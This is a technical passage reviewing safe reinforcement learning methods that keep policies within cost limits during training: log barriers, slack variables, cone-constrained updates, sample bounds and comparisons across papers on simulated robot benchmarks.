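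The required number of episodes grows with the square of the range of possible episode costs. If an episode has 1,000 steps, each with a cost of up to 1, and the limit is 25, the agent would need about 60,000 episodes, or 60 million steps, to certify a measured margin of 5. This is six times the length of an entire training run in the C-TRPO and C3PO experiments.

Bounds that use the measured variance can require far fewer episodes when costs vary little, but a small sample can miss rare disasters. If 97% of a policy's episodes have no cost and the other 3% cost 1,000 each, its expected cost is 30 per episode, yet about one in five batches of 50 episodes would contain no cost.

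Certifying a very cautious policy takes fewer episodes than certifying one near the cost limit, because the number of episodes needed falls with the square of the margin. Training can then bring the policy closer to the limit.

### Where candidates come from

The most cautious candidate is the policy with the lowest expected cost. Sometimes the designer knows it in advance, as when a robot arm can stay still. Otherwise the agent has to learn it, and may run infeasible policies while doing so. A feasible policy may not exist, or training may fail to find one, as may have happened on PointGoal2 in the LBPO experiments. Even doing nothing can become infeasible when conditions change, since a car that can safely stand still in an empty test yard can't do so on a motorway.

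A hand-written controller relies on an engineer's knowledge of the system, so it can become infeasible in conditions the engineer did not foresee, such as a heavier load or worn brakes. Training may also require a network that reproduces the controller, and the copy will have errors. If the copy's action differs from the controller's with probability x at each of T steps, the expected cost can rise by up to about xT²c_max/2, where c_max is the largest cost of one step. This bound grows with the square of T because one wrong action can add cost at every later step. With x = 0.001, T = 100 and c_max = 1, the increase could be 5, which was the entire limit in many of the gridworld experiments.

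The network does not need to copy the controller if it instead outputs a correction, initially zero, that is added to the controller's action. But a policy-gradient method needs some randomness in the actions, which can use up part of the margin below the cost limit.

With human demonstrations, the agent has to copy behaviour from records alone. It has no record of what the person would have done in states the person never reached, and copying errors may take it to such states. The person may also have reacted to something the agent's sensors do not detect.

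Offline data allow the designer to evaluate a candidate without running it. Suppose the log comes from a short-path agent with q = 0.02, and the candidate has q = 0.15. The candidate is 7.5 times as likely to cross the hazard, so each logged crossing counts 7.5 times in the estimate. This makes the range of the weighted costs 7.5 times as wide, so Hoeffding's inequality requires 56 times as many episodes. To certify a measured margin of 0.05, the designer would need about 34,000 logged episodes, compared with 600 new ones. Using logged episodes adds no new risk, but they describe the system as it was when the data were collected. If the old policy never crossed the hazard, reweighting its episodes cannot reveal the hazard's cost.

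A simulator can easily run 15,000 episodes, but they certify only the policy's cost in simulation. The formula for copying errors gives a rough estimate of how much the true cost could differ. If the simulator assigns 0.1% of the probability to the wrong next states at each of 100 steps, the true expected cost could again be about 5 higher. Jeddi and colleagues note that policies learned from stored data or in simulators tend to perform poorly when deployed in the real world, and that neural networks are overconfident on unfamiliar data.

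Zhang and colleagues trained policies for a four-legged robot in simulation and transferred them to a real one without further training. Only the policy from their own method transferred successfully, so success in a simulator is weak evidence of feasibility outside it.

### Whether the start limits where training can end

A cautious start need not lead to a cautious final policy. Occupancy measures form a convex set, and expected return and cost are linear in them. So if π_0 is a feasible start and π* the best feasible policy, then for any weight w between 0 and 1 there is a policy with expected cost

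(1 − w) J_C(π_0) + w J_C(π*) ≤ d

Its return is the same weighted average of the two returns. A line of feasible policies therefore joins every feasible starting policy to the optimal one, and the return never falls along that line.

A restricted network may be unable to represent the policies on this line. Suppose that an agent turns left or right at two successive junctions. It earns a reward of 1 for turning left twice and incurs a cost of 1 if its two turns differ. A network that cannot tell the junctions apart, or remember the first turn, uses the same probability p of turning left at both. Then

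J_R = p²  and  J_C = 2p(1 − p)

With a limit of 0.2, the feasible policies are those with p below about 0.113 or above about 0.887. The best policy is p = 1, with a reward of 1 and no cost. An agent that starts at p = 0.05 and takes small feasible steps cannot reach it, because it has to stop by about p = 0.113, where the reward is about 0.013.

If the network's input includes which way the agent turned first, the gap disappears. The agent can turn left at the first junction with any probability and then repeat whichever turn it made, with no cost. A larger network or better observations may therefore matter more than a different first policy. When neither is available, training from several certified starting policies may find a better region.

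### Infeasible starts in papers and code

Researchers often start training with an untrained network and no certificate. Liu and colleagues' Point-Gather runs with IPO, for example, began at about 0.8 bombs per episode against a limit of 0.1, so the first barrier term would be log(−0.7), which is undefined. (The 0.8 comes from a run with a limit of 1, but an untrained policy does not depend on the limit.) Their theorem assumes strict feasibility, but their pseudo-code accepts any initial parameters and goes straight to a gradient step. They do not explain how the program handled the undefined logarithm.

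An infeasible start causes a different problem for a Lyapunov method, because a negative margin makes the constant auxiliary cost negative. If the short-path agent starts at q = 0.5, its auxiliary cost is −0.3/2 = −0.15, and the constraint at the start allows q = 0.35. The next two updates allow 0.275 and 0.2375. Each update removes half of the remaining excess, so the agent approaches the limit from outside but never reaches it. The program needs another rule on the two paths, where the agent has no choice of action and no policy satisfies the negative constraint.

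Jeddi and colleagues present their transformer-based method as a way to avoid needing a feasible policy in advance, but the agent's memory is empty before the first episode.

Programmers can keep a log barrier finite in several ways. The table shows the multiplier each version implies for η = 0.05 if the logarithm is replaced at margins below 0.01.

| Below a margin of 0.01 | Margin 0.05 | Margin 0.001 | Margin −0.06 |
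|---|---|---|---|
| Same formula, η/margin | 1 | 50 | −0.83 |
| Constant barrier value | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant multiplier | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Quadratic continuation | 1 | 9.5 | 40 |

Clipping the barrier's value is the worst of these fixes because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the clipped part has no gradient. Outside the limit, only the reward would affect the short-path agent's updates, and they would raise q all the way to 1.

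OmniSafe's version of IPO instead caps the multiplier, which amounts to following the logarithm down to a small margin and then continuing along its tangent. If the cap is λ_max, the tangent begins at a margin of η/λ_max. From there outwards the objective is

J_R − λ_max (J_C − d) + constant

This is an ordinary penalty with a fixed coefficient on cost, like P3O's. The main difference is that the capped barrier also pushes feasible policies away from the cost limit.

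Because the penalty is finite, enough reward can outweigh it. If the short path earned a reward of 10 and the cap were 5, every increase in q would raise the objective, and the agent would end at q = 1. With a cap above 10, the agent's best policy would be the same as under the true log barrier. The right cap depends on the Lagrange multiplier at the optimum, which the user does not know in advance.

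The code also divides the combined reward and cost signal by one plus the multiplier, so a multiplier of 24 gives reward a weight of 1/25 and cost a weight of 24/25. A high cap on the multiplier therefore makes an infeasible agent train almost entirely to reduce cost, without enlarging the gradient. This does not ensure a feasible result. In *CSPO*'s comparison, which used OmniSafe, IPO finished over the limit on eight of nine tasks.

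### Smoothed barriers

Some methods build the continuation into the objective deliberately. *Second-Order Stein Variational Dynamic Optimization* (2024), which deals with planning trajectories, replaces the logarithm with a quadratic function near and beyond the limit, because an ordinary log barrier cannot accept an infeasible trajectory. If δ is the margin at which the quadratic part begins, the implied multiplier there is

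η(2δ − margin) / δ²

This multiplier equals η/δ where the two parts meet and keeps growing as the policy moves further outside the limit. A large enough reward can still keep the policy outside the limit. With η = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and a reward of 20 for the short path, the agent would settle at q = 0.22. With the tangent version, whose multiplier never exceeds 5, it would go to q = 1.

Zhang and colleagues' CSAC-LB (Constrained Soft Actor-Critic with Log Barrier) uses a linear smoothed barrier and needs neither a feasible start nor pre-training. It extends soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that rewards random behaviour as well as task success, by adding a critic for future cost and applying the barrier to that critic's estimates. Under strong violations, the logarithm is undefined and the barrier's linear continuation grows only in proportion to the violation. Zhang and colleagues,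 however, say that a log barrier's penalty grows exponentially in this case and that this helps the agent to recover.

In the preprint, CSAC-LB is meant to explore the region around the limit efficiently and produce a good policy for later deployment, a goal the paper explicitly distinguishes from avoiding violations during training. In the journal version, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe safety during both training and deployment as the motivation. They train two cost critics and use the higher estimate, which makes the agent less likely to underestimate cost. This should reduce violations, but it cannot make an infeasible first policy feasible.

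*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) also extends the log barrier beyond the limit. It describes the penalty as starting before a violation, once the margin falls below 1 and the negative logarithm becomes positive. That threshold has no special significance, because the penalty's gradient moves the policy, and it already pushes away from the limit at larger margins.

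### Minimising cost first

The simplest remedy is to ignore reward until the policy has a certified margin, then switch to a barrier or Lyapunov method. C-TRPO's recovery step does something similar whenever the estimated cost is over the limit. If the short-path agent starts at q = 0.5 and each update moves q by 0.1 times the slope of the objective, minimising cost alone takes q to 0.4, 0.3 and then 0.2. Only the first three policies, at q = 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, are infeasible.

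However, ignoring reward can lead the agent to a low-reward part of the feasible set. In the two-junction example, an agent that starts at p = 0.45 and minimises cost goes to p = 0, where it earns nothing. With a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost, it would instead turn left more and more often until it reached p = 1, the best policy, though it would pass through the same kind of infeasible policies on the way.

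### FCPO: a slack variable for every limit

Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization (FCPO), by Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keeps reward in the objective from the start. CPO's update has no solution if the trust region contains no policy that appears feasible. FCPO gives each limit a slack variable ξ, equal to the estimated margin, and allows it to be negative at a price. For one limit, the update maximises

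estimated J_R − σ max(0, −ξ)  subject to  estimated J_C + ξ = d

Training can now start from any policy. If the original problem has a solution, a weight σ above the largest Lagrange multiplier leaves it unchanged, as with C3PO's penalty.

The theoretical version adds an allowance to each estimate for the error caused by moving away from the current policy. Sun and colleagues prove that, with a large enough σ, a feasible policy stays feasible and an infeasible policy's total violation never increases. The theorem does not guarantee that the violation will reach zero, or how soon. With several limits, one violation can also grow if another shrinks by at least as much. A run that begins with an infeasible policy cannot have the "policy feasibility throughout training" that their introduction lists among the algorithm's properties.

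The allowance would make updates very small, so the practical version replaces it with a KL trust region. The theorem no longer applies, and the remaining bound on cost is like CPO's, with any estimated violation added. The algorithm then solves each update approximately by alternating three steps, in which "excess" means the estimated J_C minus d and ρ is a fixed weight:

1. Change the policy to increase estimated J_R − (ρ/2)(excess + ξ + λ/ρ)².
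2. Choose the ξ that minimises σ max(0, −ξ) + (ρ/2)(excess + ξ + λ/ρ)².
3. Update the multiplier by λ ← λ + ρ(excess + ξ).

Solving step 2 and substituting the result into step 3 gives a familiar rule:

λ ← min(σ, max(0, λ + ρ × excess))

This is the ordinary Lagrangian update with a ceiling of σ. FCPO can repeat it several times on one batch of episodes, using the estimated cost of the policy as it changes, so it can respond sooner than a multiplier that changes once per batch. Sun and colleagues also compare the policy step to the controller of Stooke and colleagues, because the step responds to the current excess and its change as well as to past excesses. The practical method can start from any policy, but it no longer guarantees that violations will not grow.

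### CSPO: a correction that depends on the slope of cost

*CSPO* (Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization) keeps the usual Lagrange multiplier and adds a correction whenever the estimated cost exceeds the limit. The correction comes from a geometrical question: what is the smallest change in the parameters that would bring the policy back to the limit? If cost changes approximately linearly, the required distance is the excess divided by the length of the cost gradient. CSPO aims to cover a fraction α of this distance by adding the penalty

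(α/2) w [max(0, J_C − d)]²,  where  w = 1 / (‖∇J_C‖² + a small constant)

A short move is enough where cost is steep, and a long one could overshoot, but the agent has to move further where cost is flat. The effective multiplier is λ + αw(J_C − d) at an infeasible policy. The correction vanishes at feasible policies, so it does not change the solutions of the constrained problem.

Reward can still outweigh the correction. For the short-path agent at q = 0.5, with α = 0.85 and λ = 0, the correction gives a multiplier of only 0.255, while reward has a slope of 1, so q keeps rising. The analysis in *CSPO* guarantees a fall in cost only when the violation exceeds a threshold that grows with the reward gradient. In this example the threshold is about 1.18, but the largest possible violation is 0.8, so the agent cannot recover until λ has grown.

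With the same step size as before and λ increasing by 0.5 times the excess at each update, q peaks at 0.80 for an ordinary Lagrangian agent and at 0.66 for CSPO. Both agents produce 12 infeasible policies before they first meet the limit, four times as many as when the agent minimises cost alone. But CSPO's multiplier is then 1.9, compared with 2.6 for the Lagrangian agent, so CSPO overshoots less in the cautious direction. Starting with a larger λ would shorten the recovery for both agents.

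*CSPO*'s measurements confirm that recovery is slower where cost is steep. On the simulated Ant task, the policy took an average of 3.6 training epochs to return to the limit where cost was flat and 5.3 where it was steep. On Humanoid, the averages were 2.3 and 6.2. *CSPO* describes the slower recovery as deliberate caution that preserves reward. It also notes that cost gradients can be noisy when costs are rare or change abruptly, which would make the scaling less reliable.

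The choice of metric also matters when an agent starts outside the feasible set. *CSPO* begins counting violations of the limit only after the first 30% of training. This is reasonable for studying stability near the limit, but it leaves out the period when an untrained policy is most likely to be infeasible.

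## What feasibility during training costs in reward and samples

Keeping every policy within its cost limit can reduce reward in four ways. More data or training eliminates some of these losses but not others.

If the log barrier is part of the objective, the policy stops short of the cost limit. In the ideal case, this lowers the reward by at most mη, where m is the number of constraints and η is the weight on the barrier, and the reduction lasts as long as η stays fixed. C-TRPO avoids this reduction by putting the barrier in the trust region instead.

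Sampling error requires a separate margin, because the agent can't distinguish a policy at the limit from one slightly over it. Suppose the short-path agent, whose limit is q = 0.2, must establish with 99% confidence that each policy meets the limit, using 1,000 episodes per update. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured q must be at least 0.048 below the limit, so q stops at about 0.15 and the agent loses a quarter of the best reward. With 100,000 episodes, the margin is only 0.005. The loss persists if the batch size is fixed, and it affects any method that must establish with high confidence that its policies meet the limit, with or without a barrier.

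Small steps delay reward. If the agent starts at q = 0 and each update uses half of the remaining margin, its successive policies fall short of the best return by 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on. The total shortfall is 0.4, which the best policy would earn in two updates. With C3PO's cap of 5% of the margin per update, the total is 4, or twenty updates' worth. The shortfall per update shrinks towards zero, but a run that stops early ends with a lower reward.

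Restricted exploration can also prevent the agent from finding a good policy at all. Suppose there are ten doors behind the hazard, and one has a large reward. An agent that may cross the hazard in a fifth of its episodes needs five times as many episodes as an unrestricted agent to try every door, but with a limit of zero it never reaches the doors. The loss is also permanent if the network cannot represent a feasible route from a poor region to a good one, as in the two-junction example.

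A researcher cannot tell from a low final reward which of these losses caused it. Reducing η, enlarging the batches and training for longer would each remove one of them. If reward stays low after all three changes, the agent has probably missed a better policy. They can check this by starting the same algorithm from a feasible policy with a higher return.

### Sample bounds side by side

Ni and Kamgarpour list how many samples seven policy-gradient algorithms need to come within ε of the best feasible return. Here, a simulator must be able to start an episode from any state and action.

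| Algorithm | Samples, up to constants and logarithms | Guarantee on cost | Guarantee on reward | Needs a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD | ε^−2 | average violation at most of order ε | average over the run | yes |
| PD-ANPG | ε^−3 | average violation at most of order ε | average over the run | yes |
| C-NPG-PDA | ε^−4 | average violation zero | average over the run | no |
| CRPO | ε^−6 | average violation at most of order ε | average over the run | yes |
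| PD-NAC | ε^−6 | average violation at most of order ε | average over the run | no |
| LB-SGD | ε^−6 | every policy feasible, with high probability | last policy | no |
| RPG-PD | ε^−14 | last policy feasible | last policy | yes |

LB-SGD and C-NPG-PDA are the closest comparison, since neither needs a simulator and they make similar assumptions about the policy class. Ni and Kamgarpour write in their abstract that LB-SGD requires an additional O(ε^−2) samples, but ε^−2 is the ratio of the two rates, not their difference. For ε = 0.1, the rates are 10^4 for C-NPG-PDA and 10^6 for LB-SGD, and for ε = 0.01 they are 10^8 and 10^12.

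The rest of the table makes it doubtful that this ratio measures the extra samples needed for feasibility at every update. CRPO and PD-NAC have the same rate as LB-SGD with a much weaker guarantee on cost, and RPG-PD has by far the worst rate although it allows violations until the last policy. The algorithms also use different classes of policy, and LB-SGD's guarantee on reward is stronger than C-NPG-PDA's because it covers the last policy. Each rate is an upper bound proved for one algorithm, and a better proof or algorithm could lower it, so the table cannot show how many samples feasibility itself requires.

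### A feasible final policy and feasible training

A lower bound would show how much lost reward or how many samples no algorithm can avoid. Ni and Kamgarpour, citing a 2022 paper by Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, say that feasibility during learning limits exploration and requires more accurate estimates. A small example shows how much accuracy can be needed even when only the final policy must be feasible.

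Suppose the agent can choose between a cautious policy with margin ξ and no reward, and a bold policy with a reward of 1. The bold policy's expected cost is either d or slightly more, d + e. If it is d, the agent should always use the bold policy. If it is d + e, the agent has to use the cautious policy in a fraction e/(ξ + e) of its episodes, which brings the average cost down to d and reduces the average reward by the same fraction.

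If the cost of an episode varies by an amount of order one, it takes about 1/e² episodes to tell the two cases apart. With fewer episodes, an agent that must return a feasible policy has to assume the worse case. If the true cost is d, the agent unnecessarily gives up about e/ξ in reward. To keep this loss under ε, it must detect an e of about εξ, which takes on the order of 1/(ε²ξ²) episodes. If the final policy could exceed the limit by ε, about 1/ε² episodes would be enough. With ξ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the strict limit requires about a million episodes and the relaxed one about ten thousand.

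Staying feasible at every update also restricts how the agent collects its episodes, which this bound does not account for. An agent that is allowed violations during training can run the bold policy in every episode, but one that must stay feasible throughout can run it in only a fraction ξ/(ξ + u) of them, where u is the largest excess cost it has not yet ruled out. If u is 1 at the start and ξ is 0.1, the agent can initially run the bold policy in one of every eleven episodes.

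The restriction has little effect in this example. The agent can rule out any excess above 0.1 with about a hundred bold episodes, which takes at most 1,100 episodes in total, and it can then be bold at least half the time. The cautious phase is negligible compared with the million episodes the agent needs anyway. But the example has only one unknown cost. A policy-gradient algorithm such as LB-SGD produces a new policy at every update and estimates that policy's margin from a new batch, so uncertainty about the margin restricts it at every update.

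### Methods that keep a model

Model-based methods avoid some of this repetition by reusing their data. They record what happened after each action in each state and put confidence intervals on the costs and transition probabilities. They then look for the policy with the highest plausible return among those that would meet the limit even at their highest plausible cost. If there is no such policy, as may happen at first, they run a baseline already known to be strictly feasible. As the data accumulate, the intervals narrow and the agent can run policies whose costs are closer to the limit.

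OptPess-LP (2021) and DOPE (2022) belong to this family. According to Ni and Kamgarpour, its methods guarantee convergence and safe exploration with high probability, and the versions for unknown transition probabilities apply to finite-length episodes. Their guarantees concern *regret*, the total reward lost during training compared with always running the best feasible policy. Unlike a bound on the final policy's quality, regret includes the reward lost because small steps slow learning.

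These methods are tabular, however, so they need a separate estimate for every combination of state and action. A 25 × 25 grid with four moves has 2,500 combinations. The simulated humanoid in Sun and colleagues' experiments observes 376 numbers at each step. Even if each number had only two possible values, there would be about 10^113 states, so the agent would almost never see the same one twice. Ni and Kamgarpour note that accurate models are computationally hard to build in complex environments. Model-based methods show that an agent can learn without violations when the state space is small, but their bounds do not apply to the robot tasks on which researchers usually compare barrier methods.

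### Updates restricted to a cone

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) drops the cost limit and replaces expected cost with a measure of future risk. In its simplest form, a state's risk is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. With γ = 0.99, a violation 100 steps away gives a risk of 0.37, and one 10 steps away gives 0.90. The risk is zero only if the policy never reaches an unsafe state. The version used in training also accounts for how severe each violation is.

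Cone-Constrained Policy Optimization (CCPO) calculates one direction that raises reward and another that lowers risk. If the two conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other, then adds the results with positive weights. The possible sums form a cone, hence the name. Suppose two parameters raise reward equally but only the first also raises risk. The direction that raises reward is (1, 1), and the one that lowers risk is (−1, 0). The correction changes these to (0, 1) and (−0.5, 0.5), and CCPO's weights combine them into (−0.29, 0.71). Risk falls because the first parameter decreases, and reward rises because the second increases by more than the first decreases.

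Hao and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and a small enough step, every update made under conflict has both effects. Under a further assumption, they also prove that the policy reaches nearly the lowest possible risk after finitely many updates and stays there. Neither result guarantees that the first policies are safe.

CCPO also has no risk allowance. The short-path agent has only one parameter, and its reward and risk directions are opposite. In that case CCPO follows only the risk direction, so q falls to zero and the agent gets no reward, although the CMDP would allow q = 0.2. This result is right if no episode may cross the hazard. If the designer accepts one crossing in five episodes, CCPO gives up all the available reward, and more training would not recover it.

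The loss in reward can be small when safe actions mostly also earn high reward. In an emergency-braking task, a car must stop before an obstacle while braking as gently as possible. After 1,600 updates, CCPO stopped the car in time from all 15 starting states, with a mean gap of 1.05% from optimal performance. CPO also stopped it in time from all 15, but with a gap of 39.44%. The other three methods, one of them Lagrangian, each failed from at least one starting state.

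### Four comparisons on simulated robots

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 compare constrained methods on Safety Gymnasium tasks. Each promotes its own method, so none of the comparisons is fully independent.

| Comparison | Method promoted | Tasks | Barrier and trust-region methods included | Results in the main table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CSPO* | CSPO | 9 | IPO, CPO, C-TRPO | last 100 of 500 epochs, 5 seeds |
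| Sun and colleagues | FCPO | 8 | CPO | finished policy from one training seed, tested with 10 others |
| Milosevic and colleagues | C3PO | 8 | CPO, C-TRPO | end of training, 5 seeds |
| Hao and colleagues | CCPO | 4 | CPO | last 10% of training, 5 seeds |

The first three papers set the cost limit at 25, while Hao and colleagues report the share of episodes with a violation. All four papers include at least one Lagrangian method but no Lyapunov method.

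*CSPO* compares the widest selection of methods, with no obvious conflict of interest in how it ranks the older ones. The table below compares a plain Lagrangian version of PPO with the two barrier methods.

| Task | Lagrangian reward | Lagrangian cost | C-TRPO reward | C-TRPO cost | IPO reward | IPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,134 | 24.3 | 3,043 | 18.0 | 3,124 | 26.6 |
| Humanoid | 6,415 | 25.5 | 5,451 | 15.9 | 6,270 | 30.4 |
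| HalfCheetah | 1,841 | 24.6 | 2,749 | 15.3 | 1,826 | 23.8 |
| Hopper | 607 | 22.6 | 1,597 | 23.2 | 186 | 27.1 |
| Swimmer | 64 | 30.5 | 68 | 16.5 | 45 | 25.6 |
| CarButton | 0.52 | 25.8 | 0.65 | 34.8 | 1.13 | 34.7 |
| CarGoal | 27.7 | 26.8 | 23.1 | 28.3 | 27.4 | 27.1 |
| PointButton | 9.1 | 24.1 | 6.5 | 28.9 | 7.9 | 28.6 |
| PointGoal | 21.8 | 22.0 | 19.3 | 24.8 | 23.4 | 27.5 |

C-TRPO earned less reward than the Lagrangian method on five tasks and more on four. On Ant and Humanoid, it earned 3% and 15% less and finished well below the cost limit, which fits the idea that safety reduces reward. On CarGoal, PointButton and PointGoal, however, it had less reward and a higher cost, so caution cannot explain the lower reward. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, it earned far more than the Lagrangian method, whose results there varied widely between seeds.

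CSPO finished within the limit on all nine tasks, while IPO did so only on HalfCheetah. IPO may have done worse here than it could have, because Liu and colleagues recommended searching for its barrier parameter on each task, and the list of settings gives only one penalty factor for it. CSPO's own parameter has one value for the locomotion tasks and another for navigation.

Milosevic and colleagues dispute the usual view that feasibility during training lowers the final return. They distinguish safe exploration from *safe convergence*, where only the last policy must be feasible, and argue that early feasibility can help with both. Their results partly support this. On Hopper, C3PO met the cost limit and earned much more than the plain Lagrangian method (1,674 against 240). But the Lagrangian method earned more on HalfCheetah (3,033 against 2,458) and Humanoid (5,814 against 5,389), and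 was also within the limit on both. Milosevic and colleagues say in their appendix that they hand-picked their additional examples of higher reward.

CPO's low reward on a swimming task, which Sun and colleagues cite as an example of its conservatism, more likely comes from settling on a poor way of swimming. CPO earned a reward of 39, compared with 147 for FCPO, but it was not being conservative, because its cost of 26.7 was over the limit and higher than FCPO's 19.4. Sun and colleagues also report that CPO took 22–32% more computing time because of its second-order calculations, which is unrelated to feasibility.

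In Hao and colleagues' results on CarGoal, CCPO had violations in 0.5% of episodes, compared with 47% for CPO and 48% for the Lagrangian method, and got more reward than either. On RacecarGoal, CCPO had violations in 4.5% of episodes, compared with 26% for CPO, but got 22% less reward. If a violation means an episode whose total cost is over the limit, we would expect a rate near 50% from a policy whose expected cost is right at the limit. Such a policy is feasible in the CMDP sense, so we cannot conclude from these rates that CPO failed to meet its own constraint.

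All four papers include PointGoal, in which a simple robot must reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards. Each figure below is a reward, followed in brackets by the final cost or, in the last column, the share of episodes with a violation.

| Method | *CSPO* | Sun and colleagues | Milosevic and colleagues | Hao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 22.6 (26.9) | 20.0 (26.5) | 20.4 (28.2) | 22.4 (50.2%) |
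| Plain Lagrangian | 21.8 (22.0) | not tested | 9.4 (22.5) | 19.3 (46.5%) |
| Lagrangian with PID control | 6.4 (25.1) | 9.4 (28.6) | 6.1 (21.8) | not tested |
| C-TRPO | 19.3 (24.8) | not tested | 19.3 (23.3) | not tested |
| The paper's own method | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.3 (29.8) | 23.8 (37.9) | 23.7 (4.9%) |

In every column the paper's own method earned the most reward, though FCPO and C3PO did so with costs over the limit. The results for CPO and C-TRPO agree fairly well across papers, but the plain Lagrangian method earned more than twice as much reward in *CSPO* as in Milosevic and colleagues' table, at about the same cost. Other baselines differ even more. P3O's final cost on Humanoid was 4 in Milosevic and colleagues' runs and 286 in Sun and colleagues'. Sun and colleagues' table also has identical entries for CPO and P3O on one task, which may be a copying error. With discrepancies this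 large, a gap of 10% or 20% between two methods in one paper is weak evidence of how much feasibility reduces reward.

### Whether these benchmarks test feasibility during training

None of the four papers describes certifying a feasible policy before training, and the navigation runs appear to start outside the feasible set. Hao and colleagues report that CCPO's violation rate on PointGoal and CarGoal fell rapidly early in training, so it must have started high. Sun and colleagues say that CPO rarely broke the limit "after initial exploration". Such runs can show how fast a method recovers and whether it then stays within the limit, but they can't test a guarantee that assumes a feasible start.

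The tasks that assign a cost to high speed are probably a better test, because an untrained robot can hardly run and so is likely to start within the cost limit and approach it from below. In Milosevic and colleagues' earlier experiments, C-TRPO still had positive summed violations on such tasks, which suggests that some of its updates crossed the limit.

The main tables mostly leave out what happens during training. *CSPO* does count violations, with averages ranging from 13 on Hopper to 123 on Ant for its own method, and from 28 on Swimmer to 214 on CarButton for the plain Lagrangian method. But its table of violations omits IPO, CPO and C-TRPO, the methods in the comparison that aim to keep each new policy feasible. The final costs in *CSPO* are also interquartile means, which discard the highest and lowest quarters of the results. This is a sensible way to summarise reward, but judging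 whether a policy stayed within a limit requires the highest costs.

Sun and colleagues test their finished policies by always taking the most probable action, so the policy whose cost they measure is not the one they trained. A short-path agent with q = 0.2 would never cross the hazard in such a test, and one with q = 0.6 would cross it every time. Their results show the effect on PointCircle, where FCPO's reward was about 47 in training and 96 in the test.

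Noise makes even a complete count of violations hard to interpret. An epoch in *CSPO* has 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes if each lasts 1,000 steps. In Sun and colleagues' tests on PointGoal, the standard deviation of cost was about 26 for both CPO and FCPO. If single episodes vary that much, the average over an epoch has a standard error of 5.8. A policy with a true expected cost of 20 would then appear to break the limit of 25 in about a fifth of epochs, and a policy with a true expected cost of 30 would appear feasible just as often.

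Because of this noise, an agent would need a measured cost of about 15 in one such epoch to be 95% sure that its policy is feasible. The usual scoring rule, which *CSPO*, Sun and colleagues and Milosevic and colleagues all use, ranks the method with the highest reward first among those with a mean cost below 25. A method that finishes at 24.9 therefore gets full credit, while one that keeps the margin needed for 95% confidence looks needlessly conservative. C-TRPO's costs of 15 to 18 on four of *CSPO*'s locomotion tasks are close to the level needed.

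A direct test would start every method from the same policy, with a known margin below the cost limits, and estimate each later policy's cost from many episodes not used for training. It would report the worst run as well as the average, and count the episodes spent on tuning and on certifying the starting policy. The LB-SGD experiments on Safety Gym and on a small grid come closest, but neither compares the full range of methods in the four recent papers.

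### When a barrier loses much, little or no reward

Without sampling error, a barrier does not reduce reward if the policy with the highest reward also stays furthest below the cost limit, as may be nearly true in Liu and colleagues' Point-Gather task. When reward and cost compete, a barrier in the trust region still causes no permanent loss of reward, provided that the estimates are exact, the policy class is rich enough and training lasts long enough.

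The loss in reward is small if η is small compared with the reward at stake and the batches are large enough that the error in measured cost is much smaller than the limit. Both conditions require more samples. At LB-SGD's proven rate, halving η takes 64 times as many samples, so in practice the user chooses how much reward to give up by deciding how much data to collect.

A barrier sacrifices a large share of the reward when the limit is close to the sampling error. If the short-path agent had a limit of 0.05 and still used 1,000 episodes per update, the necessary margin of 0.048 would leave it with q = 0.002, and it would lose 96% of the best reward. The loss is also larger when reward rises steeply with the allowed cost, because the reward lost to a margin is roughly the margin times the Lagrange multiplier. If the network can reach the good feasible policies only by crossing the limit,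 no choice of η or batch size will help.

If the cost limit is zero and costs are never negative, no policy is strictly feasible, so the log barrier is undefined for every policy. The user then has to accept a small positive limit or choose a method that blocks unsafe actions directly.
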